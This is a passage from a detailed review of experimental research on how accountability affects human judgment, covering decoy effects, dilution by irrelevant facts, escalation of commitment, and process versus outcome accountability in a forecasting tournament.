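Knowing in advance isn't enough if the audience is the wrong one. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, pointed out the shortcomings of two simple answers to the question of when accountability helps, and proposed a framework with several factors instead. Their 1999 review had already listed the main ones. According to Lerner and Tetlock, people are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn, before forming any opinion, that they will answer to an audience that

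- has views they don't know,
- cares about accuracy,
- cares about how they reach a judgment rather than about a specific outcome,
- is reasonably well informed, and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Including timing, there are six conditions. If each is either met or not met, there are 64 combinations, far more than a single experiment could reasonably compare. The list is a reasonable summary of many separate studies, but some conditions are better supported than others.

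Timing has the best support, because several experiments compared early with late accountability and got similar results. Their main weakness is that Tetlock ran all of them, alone or with colleagues, in laboratories where participants had little at stake.

The 1989 experiment also provides good evidence that people conform less when they don't know their audience's views. *The social context of accountability*, a thesis on job appraisals, found a similar shift towards an audience's known views. Its 191 participants rated somebody's performance, and some of them expected a supervisor to review their ratings. Those who also knew that the supervisor had a negative view of the person gave harsher ratings. It is less certain that an audience with unknown views makes people more accurate than an audience with known ones. The murder-case, essay and personality experiments did not compare the two,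 because all their accountable participants faced an audience with unknown views.

Most of the evidence that an audience must care about accuracy comes from cases where it cares about something else. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) studied account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could push each group towards the information its own constituency valued instead of the most accurate information, and it made people more confident whether or not they were right. This is more worrying than a similar result from students would be, because these were professionals doing something close to their real work. The result fits well with the claim that the audience must care about accuracy, but the most direct test would give the same people the same task and change only how much the audience cared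 about accuracy.

Many experiments support the condition about process, but they are hard to interpret. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that in most of them the participants who had to explain their reasoning didn't know what the audience would count as good reasoning. They had to look for an approach that almost anybody would accept, which encouraged them to be thorough and even-handed. In a real organisation, people usually know the approved procedure and can follow it. Some of the apparent benefit of the audience's interest in process may therefore come from participants not knowing the audience's standards. If so, these two conditions on the list partly overlap.

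There is less evidence that the audience must be well informed. The older experiments with an uninformed listener come closest to testing this, but their participants had to describe someone rather than justify an impression, so the task differed as well as the listener. The second experiment by Sedikides and colleagues suggests that the audience doesn't need to be especially distinguished, since the audience's high status didn't explain why students gave themselves lower marks. In the 1989 experiment, the audience was just another participant. An audience probably has to know enough to raise a sensible objection, but knowing more than that may not matter much.

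The need for a legitimate reason is plausible, but it has the weakest support of the six. Patil and colleagues describe how small changes in wording can alter what people think an audience wants. "Justify your views" sounds like an interrogation, while a request to help someone understand those views sounds curious. An experimenter can also ask people to explain a conclusion or require them to, and the audience can seem friendly, sceptical or hostile. Patil and colleagues say that researchers have not yet fully investigated the effects of these signals, but they cite many studies in which people reacted badly to systems of control that treated them as lazy or incompetent. This doesn't necessarily mean that such people reason worse, although resentful people seem unlikely to look for flaws in their own arguments.

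Tetlock gave a shorter list of conditions in the interview with Julie Beck, which Government Executive (2017) also published. He said people criticise their own views in advance if they respect the audience, don't know what it thinks, and are under no pressure to defend what they have said before. His condition of respect may cover much of what the review splits into knowledge and legitimacy. Tetlock also said that most forms of accountability don't lead to this self-criticism, which is plausible, because most people at work know what their boss thinks and have a record to defend.

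### When does harder thinking find the answer?

Lerner and Tetlock's conditions are about whether people will think self-critically, but people can do that and still get the answer wrong. In *The Effect of Accountability on Susceptibility to Decision Errors* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Peter Nye proposed that accountability reduces an error if people can tell which answer will look more rational to others, or if thinking more thoroughly would lead them to the right one.

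Suppose a manager takes over a half-finished product on which the company has spent $400,000. Finishing it will cost another $100,000, and the finished product will bring in $60,000. The company has lost the $400,000 whatever she does, so its total loss will be $400,000 if she stops now and $440,000 if she finishes the product. She may still be tempted to finish it so that the $400,000 won't go to waste.

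This case meets both parts of the principle. The manager can find the answer by comparing the two totals, and she can guess how a proposal to spend $100,000 to earn $60,000 would sound to the finance director. If she expects that conversation, she is likely to do the sum first. It also helps that she has only just taken over, because the person who started the project would have an earlier decision to defend and might spend the same effort finding reasons to expect better sales.

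A well-known problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky doesn't meet the principle, at least for people without training in statistics. About 45 babies are born each day in a large hospital and about 15 in a small one. Over a year, which hospital will have more days when over 60% of the babies born are boys? A common answer is that the two will have about the same number. The right answer is the small hospital, because percentages vary more in small groups. If boys and girls are equally likely, the chance of at least 10 boys among 15 babies is about 15%, and the chance of at least 28 among 45 is about 7%, so the small hospital would average roughly 55 such days a year and the large one roughly 25.

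Someone who expects to justify the wrong answer can say that a baby is as likely to be a boy in one hospital as in the other, which is true and easy to explain. Another hour of thought may only make them surer of their answer. A few people will find the right answer by imagining a tiny hospital with one birth a day, where 100% of the babies are boys on about half of all days. But most people who don't already know about sample size have no particular reason to try this, and expecting to explain their answer doesn't give them one.

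Whether a task meets the principle's conditions depends partly on the person. A statistician will recognise the hospital problem at once, and a little more care may be enough to keep her from slipping. This makes the principle harder to test, because whether or not accountability reduces an error, a researcher can explain the result afterwards by saying that people were or weren't able to find the answer. To avoid this, the researcher could ask a separate group who aren't held accountable which answer would look more rational, or give them extra time and see whether they improve, before predicting what accountability will do.

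The principle does fit most of the successes. A juror who thinks longer about the evidence can notice that the alibi came last, and a reader can remember that someone other than the writer chose the essay's position. In the framing problems that Vieider studied, a person who prepares reasons for a choice may notice that the same reasons apply when the wording changes. Tetlock and Boettger similarly observed that research up to 1989 had tested the benefits of accountability only on tasks where more complex thinking was likely to reduce the error. We therefore can't infer much from the successes about how likely accountability is to help on a randomly chosen task.

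Expecting to give reasons improves judgment more reliably when thorough thought leads to the right answer than when people merely pick the answer that will look rational. In the first case they improve because they understand the problem better, while in the second they rely on the audience's idea of what is rational, which can be wrong. For example, taking every available fact into account looks careful, but it weakened predictions about the student Robert when some of the facts were useless. In the hospital problem, someone who expects an audience that also believes the two hospitals are equal has even less reason to look for a better answer.

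## When does it make judgment worse?

Extra thought doesn't help in the hospital problem, and in some other tasks it makes judgment worse, because people who search harder for things to consider also find irrelevant ones. The best-documented example is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken a sound prediction. Richard Nisbett and colleagues demonstrated it in 1981. When they told people that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, people drew strong conclusions about the student's grades. When people also learned something useless, such as how many plants the student kept, they predicted grades closer to the average.

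### Irrelevant facts

Suppose students who study 31 hours a week average 3.6 on a 4.0 grade scale, and tennis players do neither better nor worse than other students who study as much. Then tennis players who study 31 hours a week also average 3.6, and lowering the prediction to 3.3 because a student plays tennis is a mistake. Nisbett and colleagues explained the mistake by saying that people predict from resemblance. A student who does nothing but study closely matches the usual picture of someone with high grades, and each detail about tennis or house plants makes the match less exact.

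Tetlock and Boettger predicted that accountability would enlarge this error. They tested 160 undergraduates, ten in each of 16 groups, on the student Robert and on a second case. Half the participants expected a taped interview about how they had formed their impressions, and the other half were promised confidentiality. Everyone learned that Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and some participants learned nothing else. The experimenters told everyone to predict 3.0, roughly the average at their university, if they felt they had no useful information. The distance between a prediction and 3.0 therefore measures how much weight the participant gave the evidence.

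The second case was a psychotherapy patient called David. Participants rated how likely he was to be a child abuser on a scale from 1 to 11, where 6 meant no more or less likely than anyone else. Some read that he had violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem, while others read that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. The irrelevant facts included his IQ of 110 and a back injury from skiing. The researchers counted a fact as irrelevant only if at least 80% of a separate group of students had called it worthless for the prediction.

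The table gives the average distance from the midpoint in each case. A larger number means a more extreme prediction.

| What participants read | Robert, accountable | Robert, not accountable | David, accountable | David, not accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful facts only | 0.62 | 0.58 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Useful and irrelevant facts | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Useful facts that conflicted | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
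| More useful facts that agreed | 0.78 | 0.67 | 3.65 | 2.65 |

If Robert studies 31 hours, these averages correspond to a predicted grade of about 3.62 from accountable participants who knew only his hours. Those who also knew about his tennis and his cheerfulness predicted about 3.11, close to what they would predict if they knew nothing useful about him. Among participants who weren't accountable, the prediction fell from 3.58 to 3.32. The irrelevant facts reduced the effect of study hours on the prediction by more than four fifths for accountable participants and by a little under half for the others.

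When accountable participants had only the useful fact, they made predictions just as extreme as everyone else's. When the additional facts agreed with the first one, for example that a hard-working Robert also enjoyed intellectual activities, they made more extreme predictions than the others did. If they had simply been avoiding extreme answers because a grade near the average is easier to defend, their predictions would have been less extreme than the others' in both cases.

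Although caution doesn't explain the dilution, accountability does make people more cautious in some other tasks. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) cites experiments in which accountability made people avoid risks and uncertain odds rather indiscriminately.

Accountable participants read the material more thoroughly, but they were no better at telling which of it mattered. Their predictions for Robert were 0.11 from the average when they were given irrelevant facts and 0.075 when they were given facts that conflicted with what they already knew. They treated tennis and cheerfulness almost like conflicting evidence. The other participants distinguished the two kinds of fact somewhat better (0.32 against 0.175), and the contrast was much sharper for David.

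The participants' notes suggest how this happened. One accountable participant reasoned that Robert's occasional sport showed a high energy level, which should help his grades. Someone who reasons this way about a list of irrelevant facts will find some reasons to expect good grades and others to expect bad ones, and will end up near the middle. Accountability made the notes more complex only when participants had several facts. When the facts about Robert included irrelevant ones, the complexity of the notes averaged 2.10 among accountable participants and 1.50 among the others. When the hours of study were the only fact, the two groups' notes were about equally complex.

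Complexity probably explains only part of the result. When Tetlock and Boettger adjusted for it statistically, the additional dilution among accountable people shrank but didn't disappear. Among participants who weren't accountable, complexity had little to do with dilution. The ordinary dilution may therefore come from quick judgments of resemblance, as Nisbett and colleagues thought, and the additional dilution from laboriously reading too much into the information. Each average in the table comes from only 20 people, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, though the pattern was similar in both cases.

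Tetlock and Boettger also give an argument in the participants' defence. In ordinary conversation, people mention things because they matter. If a professor who is asked about a student's grades mentions that the student is cheerful, the professor is presumably hinting at something, and it is sensible to wonder what. The participants may have assumed that the experimenters had likewise chosen the facts for a reason, and an upcoming interview would make it seem rude or careless to ignore them. The experimenters warned everyone that the information might not be useful, but a short warning may not have been enough to override a lifelong habit of assuming that what people mention is relevant.

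This defence works better when someone who knows the subject has chosen the evidence. An intelligence analyst who receives ten documents from such a colleague can reasonably assume that all ten matter. The analyst can't assume this if a computer has collected every document that mentions a factory, and a reviewer who asks "did you take everything into account?" will push the analyst towards the mistake that Robert's judges made.

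Weighing more considerations helped in the murder case, where people's first reaction neglected good evidence, but it made judgments about Robert worse, because the first reaction was about right and the other information was irrelevant. Tetlock and Boettger report that complex thinking, which had reduced overconfidence in the personality task, made people underconfident here. Before asking staff to justify their judgments, an organisation would need to know whether they typically use too little of the available evidence or too much. Often it doesn't know, because finding out requires a record of which facts turned out to be predictive.

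### Choosing what is easy to defend

Robert's judges had to estimate a number. People who have to choose between options can also go wrong by picking the one with the best argument rather than the one they would most like to have. These are often the same option, but experimenters can separate them by adding an option that only supplies an argument.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 business students to choose between products such as two six-packs of beer, one costing $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and the other costing $2.80 with a rating of 75. Some students also saw what psychologists call a decoy, a third beer that cost $3.10 and had a rating of 75. Nobody has a reason to buy it, since the $2.80 beer is just as good and cheaper. The decoy doesn't help a buyer judge whether ten points of quality are worth 90 cents, but it does help them justify choosing the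 $2.80 beer, which is now clearly better than at least one alternative. For other students, the decoy was a $2.20 beer with a rating of 65, which made the $1.90 beer look good instead.

Half the students expected their choices to appear under their names in a booklet that the class would evaluate, and knew they might have to justify them. The other half answered anonymously. Among the anonymous students, 67% chose the $2.80 beer when the decoy favoured it and 57% when the decoy favoured its rival, a difference of 10 percentage points. Among the accountable students, the figures were 87% and 53%, a difference of 34 points. Across the two beers and two cars that Simonson tested, accountability increased the decoy's influence by an average of about 17 points.

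The students in Simonson's experiment didn't know what their classmates valued in a beer. An argument about either price or quality could fail with classmates who cared about the other. But one beer was cheaper than another of the same quality, and that was true whatever their classmates wanted. Lerner and Tetlock list an audience with unknown views among the conditions that encourage self-criticism, but here, not knowing the audience's views probably made the students more attracted to an argument that was beside the point.

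Simonson also expected accountability to strengthen people's preference for middle options. One calculator had 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair. When it was the middle of three calculators, 48% of students chose it, compared with 26% when it was at one end. A middle option seems safe because it isn't the worst, whichever feature the audience cares about. Accountability strengthened this preference in a pilot study with 147 students. In the larger study the preference was strong, but accountability increased it by only 2.6 points on average, which could easily be due to chance.

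The explanation may be what people expect critics to say about a compromise. Simonson asked another 100 students how a class would react to various choices. They expected a middle option to attract less criticism than an extreme one, but not to be any easier to justify. Some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy" or as settling for mediocrity. People who only fear criticism may therefore choose the middle option, while people who must defend their choice in a speech may want an option that is best at something.

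Taking the middle option isn't always a mistake either, since it can be a sensible hedge for a buyer who doesn't know whether repairs or functions will matter more. The decoy result is better evidence of an error, because an option that nobody should want gives no information about how the other two compare.

Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, got a weaker result with 242 business students, who chose either a job for themselves or a manager for a company. The option the decoy favoured was chosen by 68% of the students who weren't accountable and 76% of those who were told they would have to write an explanation for a graduate student and perhaps give an interview. This difference could be due to chance, so the experiment shows at most that accountability failed to protect people from the decoy. The instructions may have been too mild,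 since only 49% of the accountable students reported expecting to explain themselves.

The students' written explanations fit Simonson's account somewhat better than their choices do. In the accountable group, 38% pointed out that the decoy was worse than the option it favoured, compared with 15% of the others. Across the whole experiment, 52 of the 53 students who made this point chose the favoured option. But they wrote their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

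A third group of students neither expected an interview nor answered to anyone. Connolly and colleagues only reminded them that they might later regret their choice, and 41% chose the favoured option, which is no sign of a decoy effect. These students also reported thinking more about how to justify the choice to themselves. Connolly and colleagues conclude that people hold their reasons to a higher standard when they are the ones who will have to live with the choice. The fact that one job beats another may satisfy an interviewer without satisfying the person who has to do the job.

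This contrast needs more testing. FORRT's *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study, by Xiao and colleagues in 2020, and classes its outcome as mixed. Overall, the evidence gives little reason to expect accountability to reduce the influence of decoys, and only moderate reason to think that accountability increases it.

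### The evidence one's own group respects

Simonson's students had to guess what would persuade their classmates, but people at work usually know which arguments their colleagues and bosses accept. That knowledge can affect how much weight they give a piece of evidence. The advertising professionals whom Brown studied in *Do the Right Thing* came from departments with quite different ideas about what makes a judgment sound. Account managers and researchers tend to answer to people who like numbers, and creative staff to people who value empathy and personal judgment.

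The participants first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements. They then received market research on the advertisements and predicted how much consumers would like each one. From this, Brown could estimate statistically how much weight each person gave to their own opinion and to the research. For example, if someone privately disliked an advertisement that had tested well but predicted that consumers would like it, this would suggest that the person was relying on the research.

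Account managers and researchers who were held accountable gave the research more weight than colleagues in their departments who weren't, while accountable creative staff gave it less. Both groups had the same figures and task, so accountability can't have moved both closer to the weight the research deserved, unless the first group would otherwise have given it too little and the second too much. Brown concluded that people favoured the way of deciding that their own part of the agency approved of. This is a kind of conformity to a method rather than to a particular answer. That makes it harder to notice, because someone who always trusts the numbers can reach unpopular conclusions and still be following the department's preference.

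Brown also varied how informative the research was, and here accountability seems to have helped. When the research was of little use, accountable participants relied more on their own judgment. The students who judged Robert hadn't managed to discount worthless evidence. Perhaps the professionals did better because they had years of experience with good and bad market research, while the students had little practice in predicting grades from information about tennis. Accountability may make experienced people both more alert to the quality of evidence and more inclined to rely on the kind their department prefers.

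Both effects can make the members of a group harder to persuade. If an agency asks each department to justify its prediction, the researchers will come to the discussion with more faith in the research and the creative staff with less. Brown warned that a mixed group may therefore find it harder to agree. Some disagreement is useful if the group examines it. But these professionals, unlike Robert's judges, also became more confident when they were accountable, and people who feel surer without being more accurate see less reason to listen to others.

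### Standing by a failing decision

Once people have stated a position, accountability tends to make them bolster it defensively. Tetlock and colleagues found this in students who had only marked their opinions on a form. A manager who has put millions into a project has much more to defend. Organisational psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing to invest in a course of action despite growing evidence that it is failing.

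The classic experiment is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Staw had 240 undergraduates play a financial officer at a company with a consumer products division and an industrial products division. Some participants chose which division would receive $10 million. Others learned that an earlier officer had made the choice. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the funded division had either recovered or declined further while the other improved. Participants then divided another $20 million between the two.

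Staw found that people gave more money to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. He attributed this to self-justification. Moving the money elsewhere would mean admitting that their first decision was wrong, while investing more let them keep believing that it would turn out right.

This explanation doesn't require an audience, since people can feel the need to justify a decision to themselves. In *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), Frederick Fox and Staw added outside pressure. Business students played administrators whose policy was doing badly. The experimenters varied the administrators' job security and how strongly the board had resisted the policy. Administrators with insecure jobs and a board that had strongly resisted the policy put more money into it.

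These administrators may not have been judging badly. Suppose investing another $1 million has a 10% chance of rescuing a policy and returning $3 million to the company. The investment would return $300,000 on average, less than it costs, so the company should refuse it. But an administrator who expects to lose his job if the policy fails gains a 10% chance of keeping it, and he pays nothing. He could estimate the odds correctly and still invest. Better reasoning wouldn't change his incentive, so the board would have to change what happens to people who admit a failure.

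Staw's original finding has replicated only in part. Dhanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online and registered their plan in advance. Participants who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it an average of $8.41 million of the $20 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it $6.99 million. People favoured their own decisions but also responded to results, giving the division they had chosen $11.49 million when it was doing well. Even those responsible for a failing choice gave most of the new money to the other division, which looks more like gradual withdrawal than escalation.

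The gap between people who had chosen a division and people who had inherited the choice was also larger after good news ($2.47 million) than after bad news ($1.42 million). Self-justification should produce the reverse, because people don't need to justify a success. The gap may simply reflect which division people preferred from the start. People who choose a division presumably do so because something in the case description made it look better to them, and they may still think so five years later. People who inherit a choice often get a division they wouldn't have picked. The two groups would then divide the money differently even if nobody cared about having been wrong.

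Other attempts to repeat the experiment have not clearly succeeded either. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek and colleagues (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the atlas entry on Staw's paper, also lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt with a mixed outcome. None of these studies repeated the conditions that Fox and Staw added. A participant who spends imaginary money for a few minutes has little to lose by changing course, so these results are weaker evidence about an administrator whose job depends on a policy.

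Evidence on whether an audience makes escalation worse is also mixed. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found that people were equally likely to escalate in public and in private. They suggest that people may have learned long ago how others judge those who give up, and apply the same standard when nobody is looking. If so, an organisation can't prevent escalation just by letting people make their decisions in private. The standard may have some basis, since in the same research people who had escalated later returned 15% more money in a test of trustworthiness than people who had cut their losses. A board that thinks less of managers who change course may therefore be right that they are less trustworthy on average, but may still lose money by teaching managers to persist.

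## Is it better to answer for one's reasoning or for one's results?

A board that wants managers to give up on failing projects could judge them by how they made their decisions instead of by how the projects turn out. Managers who answer for results (outcome accountability) have a reason to delay or hide a failure, while those who answer for their reasoning (process accountability) can admit the failure and still show that they decided sensibly. For a long time, most psychologists who compared the two preferred process accountability.

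Outside psychology the choice is more controversial. Patil and colleagues describe disputes over it in schools, health care, auditing and intelligence agencies. Supporters of process accountability argue that rewarding the lucky and punishing the unlucky is unfair and wasteful. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that employees judged on their process will go through the approved motions and then claim they did all they could. Patil and colleagues also observe that partisans tend to want strict outcome accountability for people they distrust, and process accountability, which protects against bad luck, for people they trust.

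### The case for judging the reasoning

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared accountability for procedure with accountability for outcome in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996). As *What I do or how I do it* (2021) describes the experiment, participants chose jurors for a fictional court case. Those who had to justify their procedure made more use of the information about the potential jurors, which went with more accurate choices only when the information was relevant to the case. Patil and colleagues report that process accountability also improved calibration. Sluga's dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment* (2021), adds that the two groups didn't differ in how they gathered information, so the process group apparently made more use of the same information.

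Siegel-Jacobs and Yates offered two explanations. The first is stress. People who answer for results know they may fail through no fault of their own, and the worry makes their thinking rigid, while people who answer for their reasoning feel safe as long as they can defend it. The second is a lack of guidance. Telling people to be right doesn't show them how, and Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

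Neither explanation has much support. Sluga knows of only one study that measured stress, a 2017 experiment by Häusser and colleagues on generating product ideas, and stress was about the same under both kinds of accountability. The usual process instruction also gives hardly any guidance, since it tells people they will have to explain their reasoning but not how to reason.

The results may simply reflect other differences in how the experimenters treated the groups. Patil and colleagues point out that participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests that somebody takes their views seriously. In several experiments, including the one by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, participants under outcome accountability had no interview and just earned a bonus for good answers. Vieider found that money and accountability have different effects, so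 comparing an interview with a bonus doesn't cleanly test accountability for reasoning against accountability for results.

Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) made the most practical claim for process accountability. It compared ways of reducing escalation of commitment and found that people who had to justify how they decided put less money into a losing course of action than people who had to answer for the results. Simonson and Staw concluded that process accountability could be a powerful remedy.

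Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) couldn't reproduce this. FORRT's replication atlas, in its entry *Deescalation strategies*, lists theirs as the only replication of the paper and classes it as failed. Their first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible and found neither effect. Their second used more participants and a stronger form of accountability, and again neither kind of accountability made a difference. A weak manipulation is therefore unlikely to explain the failure. The board may have good reasons to ask managers about their reasoning, but it shouldn't count on that alone to end bad projects.

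Other comparisons still favour process accountability. In a 2002 experiment by Brtek and Motowidlo, for example, participants watched recorded job interviews and predicted how well the candidates would perform. Those who answered for their process worked more systematically and predicted more accurately. Sluga concludes that most direct comparisons also favour process accountability, with some exceptions. But nearly all these comparisons took place in a single session, so participants who answered for their results had little or no chance to learn from them.

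### A ten-month forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,850 people, most of them highly educated, who had ten months to learn in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence community. The researchers included Tetlock, who had done much to establish the older view. Between August 2014 and June 2015, participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January or whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They gave probabilities, could write down their reasons, and could change their forecasts until a question closed.

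The people in the main comparison took a 90-minute online course in forecasting. Its advice included starting from how often similar events had happened in the past and reviewing their mistakes. The researchers then assigned them at random to three groups. They told the outcome group that only accuracy would count, the process group that only the quality of their forecasting process would count, and the hybrid group that both would count equally.

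The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. Suppose someone gives a 75% chance that North Korea will test a missile and a 25% chance that it won't. If the test happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If it doesn't, the score is 1.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible.

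The Brier score gives people no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.42 if she says so. If she says 90% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.50, the same as if she said 50% every time. Outcome accountability in this tournament therefore rewarded honest probabilities, which most organisations fail to do when they judge people by results.

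Scoring the process was harder. Half of each process score was based on behaviours that had correlated with accuracy in the tournament's first three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. Participants knew roughly how the researchers had built this half of the score, but not which behaviours counted. For the other half, trained forecasters from outside the experiment rated participants' written reasons for usefulness and for how well participants had applied the course. About 11 of these raters scored each text, without seeing the author's name or forecast.

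Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. They also recorded how often the outside forecasters changed their own forecasts after reading someone's reasons.

| What people answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Results and process | 0.297 | 9.9% |
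| Process only | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate and the process group the least. The gap was about 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be chance. The outcome group's score is about what someone would get on a yes-or-no question by always giving the right answer a 63% probability, and the process group's is about what they would get by always giving it 59%.

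Among individual forecasters, the difference was smaller still. Process forecasters did slightly worse than outcome forecasters on the Brier score, but not on a simpler measure that doesn't square the errors. Hybrid forecasters were about as accurate as outcome forecasters on both measures.

Individuals in the outcome and process groups did equally well on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones. In the averaged forecasts, its lead also widened between the day a question opened and the day it closed. Chang and colleagues had thought the process group might lead at first, because following good guidelines would save newcomers from obvious mistakes, but it didn't.

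Their explanation for the growing gap is that people who answered for results could try an approach and drop it if it scored badly, while people who answered for their process had more reason to stay close to the guidelines. In all three groups, people who reported using the guidelines more were also more accurate, so the guidelines weren't bad. Yet the process group had the strongest incentive to report using them and still did worst. Perhaps some of its members learned to display the guidelines rather than to apply them well. For example, a forecaster can label a comment as a comparison with past cases after picking a misleading set of cases.

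Another explanation is that the groups received different feedback. Outcome and hybrid forecasters got accuracy scores whenever a question they had answered closed, about three times a month. Process forecasters found out what had happened, but got a detailed breakdown of their accuracy only after the season. They may have fallen behind because they lacked these scores rather than because of what they had to answer for. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same accuracy scores and varying only what they are judged on. In practice, accuracy feedback and accountability for results usually come together, because an organisation has to measure results before it can judge anyone by them.

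The tournament provides weaker evidence that accountability of any kind is better than none. On a separate platform, people who answered for results scored 0.282 and people who answered for nothing scored 0.411, a much larger gap than the one between outcome and process accountability. But the paper describes the assignment to these two groups as random in one place and not random in another, and it reports that they were poorly matched. The unaccountable group also received no forecasting course and no feedback. The missing feedback might explain the gap, but the missing course probably doesn't, because a separate group of outcome forecasters who hadn't taken the course did as well as those who had.

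*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, gives another reason not to generalise from the tournament. In its studies, accountability generally didn't improve judgment on politically charged tasks or on tasks with a large element of chance, and sometimes made it worse. Certain kinds of accountability helped in some settings.

### Explaining well and being right

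The process forecasters did persuade readers more often. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing a process forecaster's reasons, compared with 8.2% for an outcome forecaster's. Someone who knows that others will grade her reasons has to spell out what she might otherwise leave as a hunch, which makes her reasons easier for others to use.

When readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the writer came from. If this rate held equally in every group, a thousand readings of process forecasters' reasons would lead to about 90 improved forecasts and 16 worse ones, compared with about 70 and 12 for outcome forecasters' reasons. Process accountability therefore helped a group share what its members knew by leading more readers to change their forecasts.

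This evidence suggests that an intelligence agency that needs only a number from each analyst would do best to judge them by accuracy. An agency whose analysts have to learn from each other might prefer the hybrid system, because the hybrid group persuaded readers nearly as often as the process group and gave up little accuracy. However, Chang and colleagues tried only one version of each system, with the hybrid split evenly between the two, and they acknowledge that better guidelines might have helped the process group more.

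### Whether the procedure fits the task

The tournament's results conflict with those of the older experiments on which kind of accountability works better. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled seven papers with nine experiments, including the tournament, to find out whether the task explains the conflict. The study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also qualified but was left out because it didn't report enough figures.

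Over all nine experiments, people did better under outcome accountability by 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.21 in its favour to 0.03 in favour of process accountability. But the results varied widely between experiments. Outcome accountability led by 0.48 on the six tasks that Sharon and colleagues classed as complex, while process accountability led by 0.96 on the three they classed as simple. They suggest that complex tasks and having to explain oneself both take mental effort, and that the two together can be more than people can handle.

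Complexity is a doubtful explanation. Two reviewers with expertise in nursing scored the complexity of each task, and gave thinking up new product ideas the lowest possible score. In two similar experiments, participants predicted how well job applicants would perform. One was classed as complex because the job required abstract thinking, and the other as simple because the job required orderly work, although their scores differed by only one point. Results also varied widely within each class. Sharon and colleagues estimate that chance explains less than a tenth of the variation among the complex tasks and about a sixth among the simple ones.

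The paper's list of group sizes shows one experiment with 80 participants under outcome accountability and none under process accountability, which would leave nothing to compare. The sizes also add up to 1,362 participants, not the 1,080 that the paper reports. With so few experiments, most of them on students, the overall average shows little more than that neither kind of accountability is always better. Similarly, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability had an advantage for simpler judgments but not for more complex ones.

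The job-applicant experiments, from Patil, Tetlock and Mellers's *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (2017), suggest another explanation. According to Sluga, they showed that people perform better under outcome accountability than under process accountability when the process standard is specific and doesn't suit the task. Whether the approved procedure works for a task may therefore matter more than how complex the task is.

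Suppose a company tells its recruiters to score applicants on neatness, punctuality and following instructions. This procedure may work well for hiring people who check invoices but poorly for hiring people who design experiments. Recruiters who answer for following the procedure will use it for both jobs, so they will hire good invoice checkers and bad experimenters, and nobody will be able to blame them. Recruiters who answer only for how the new employees perform may abandon the procedure for both jobs, which helps them hire experimenters but hurts them when they hire invoice checkers. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers call the first danger mindless conformity and the second reckless deviation.

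Both dangers appear in earlier research. Chang and colleagues cite a 1999 flight-simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants held accountable for outcomes improvised better when conditions changed than those held accountable for process. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to use a rule the experimenters had explained to them, apparently hoping to find a better one.

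This hope can lower accuracy when chance causes the remaining errors. If a rule gets 70% of yes-or-no cases right and nobody can predict which cases it will get wrong, 70% is the best anyone can do. A person who can't accept the errors and departs from the rule in a random quarter of cases will be right only 60% of the time.

### Trying something new

*What I do or how I do it* reports nearly the opposite of the inference that organisations should use process accountability to keep people on a proven path and outcome accountability to get them to explore. In its experiment, 227 business students ran a virtual lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing the location, colour, price and recipe, and saw their profit after each round. A letter from the previous manager described settings that had earned about 90 units of an invented currency and said he had experimented with everything except the location.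 A round counted as exploration if a student moved to a new location or made a substantial change there.

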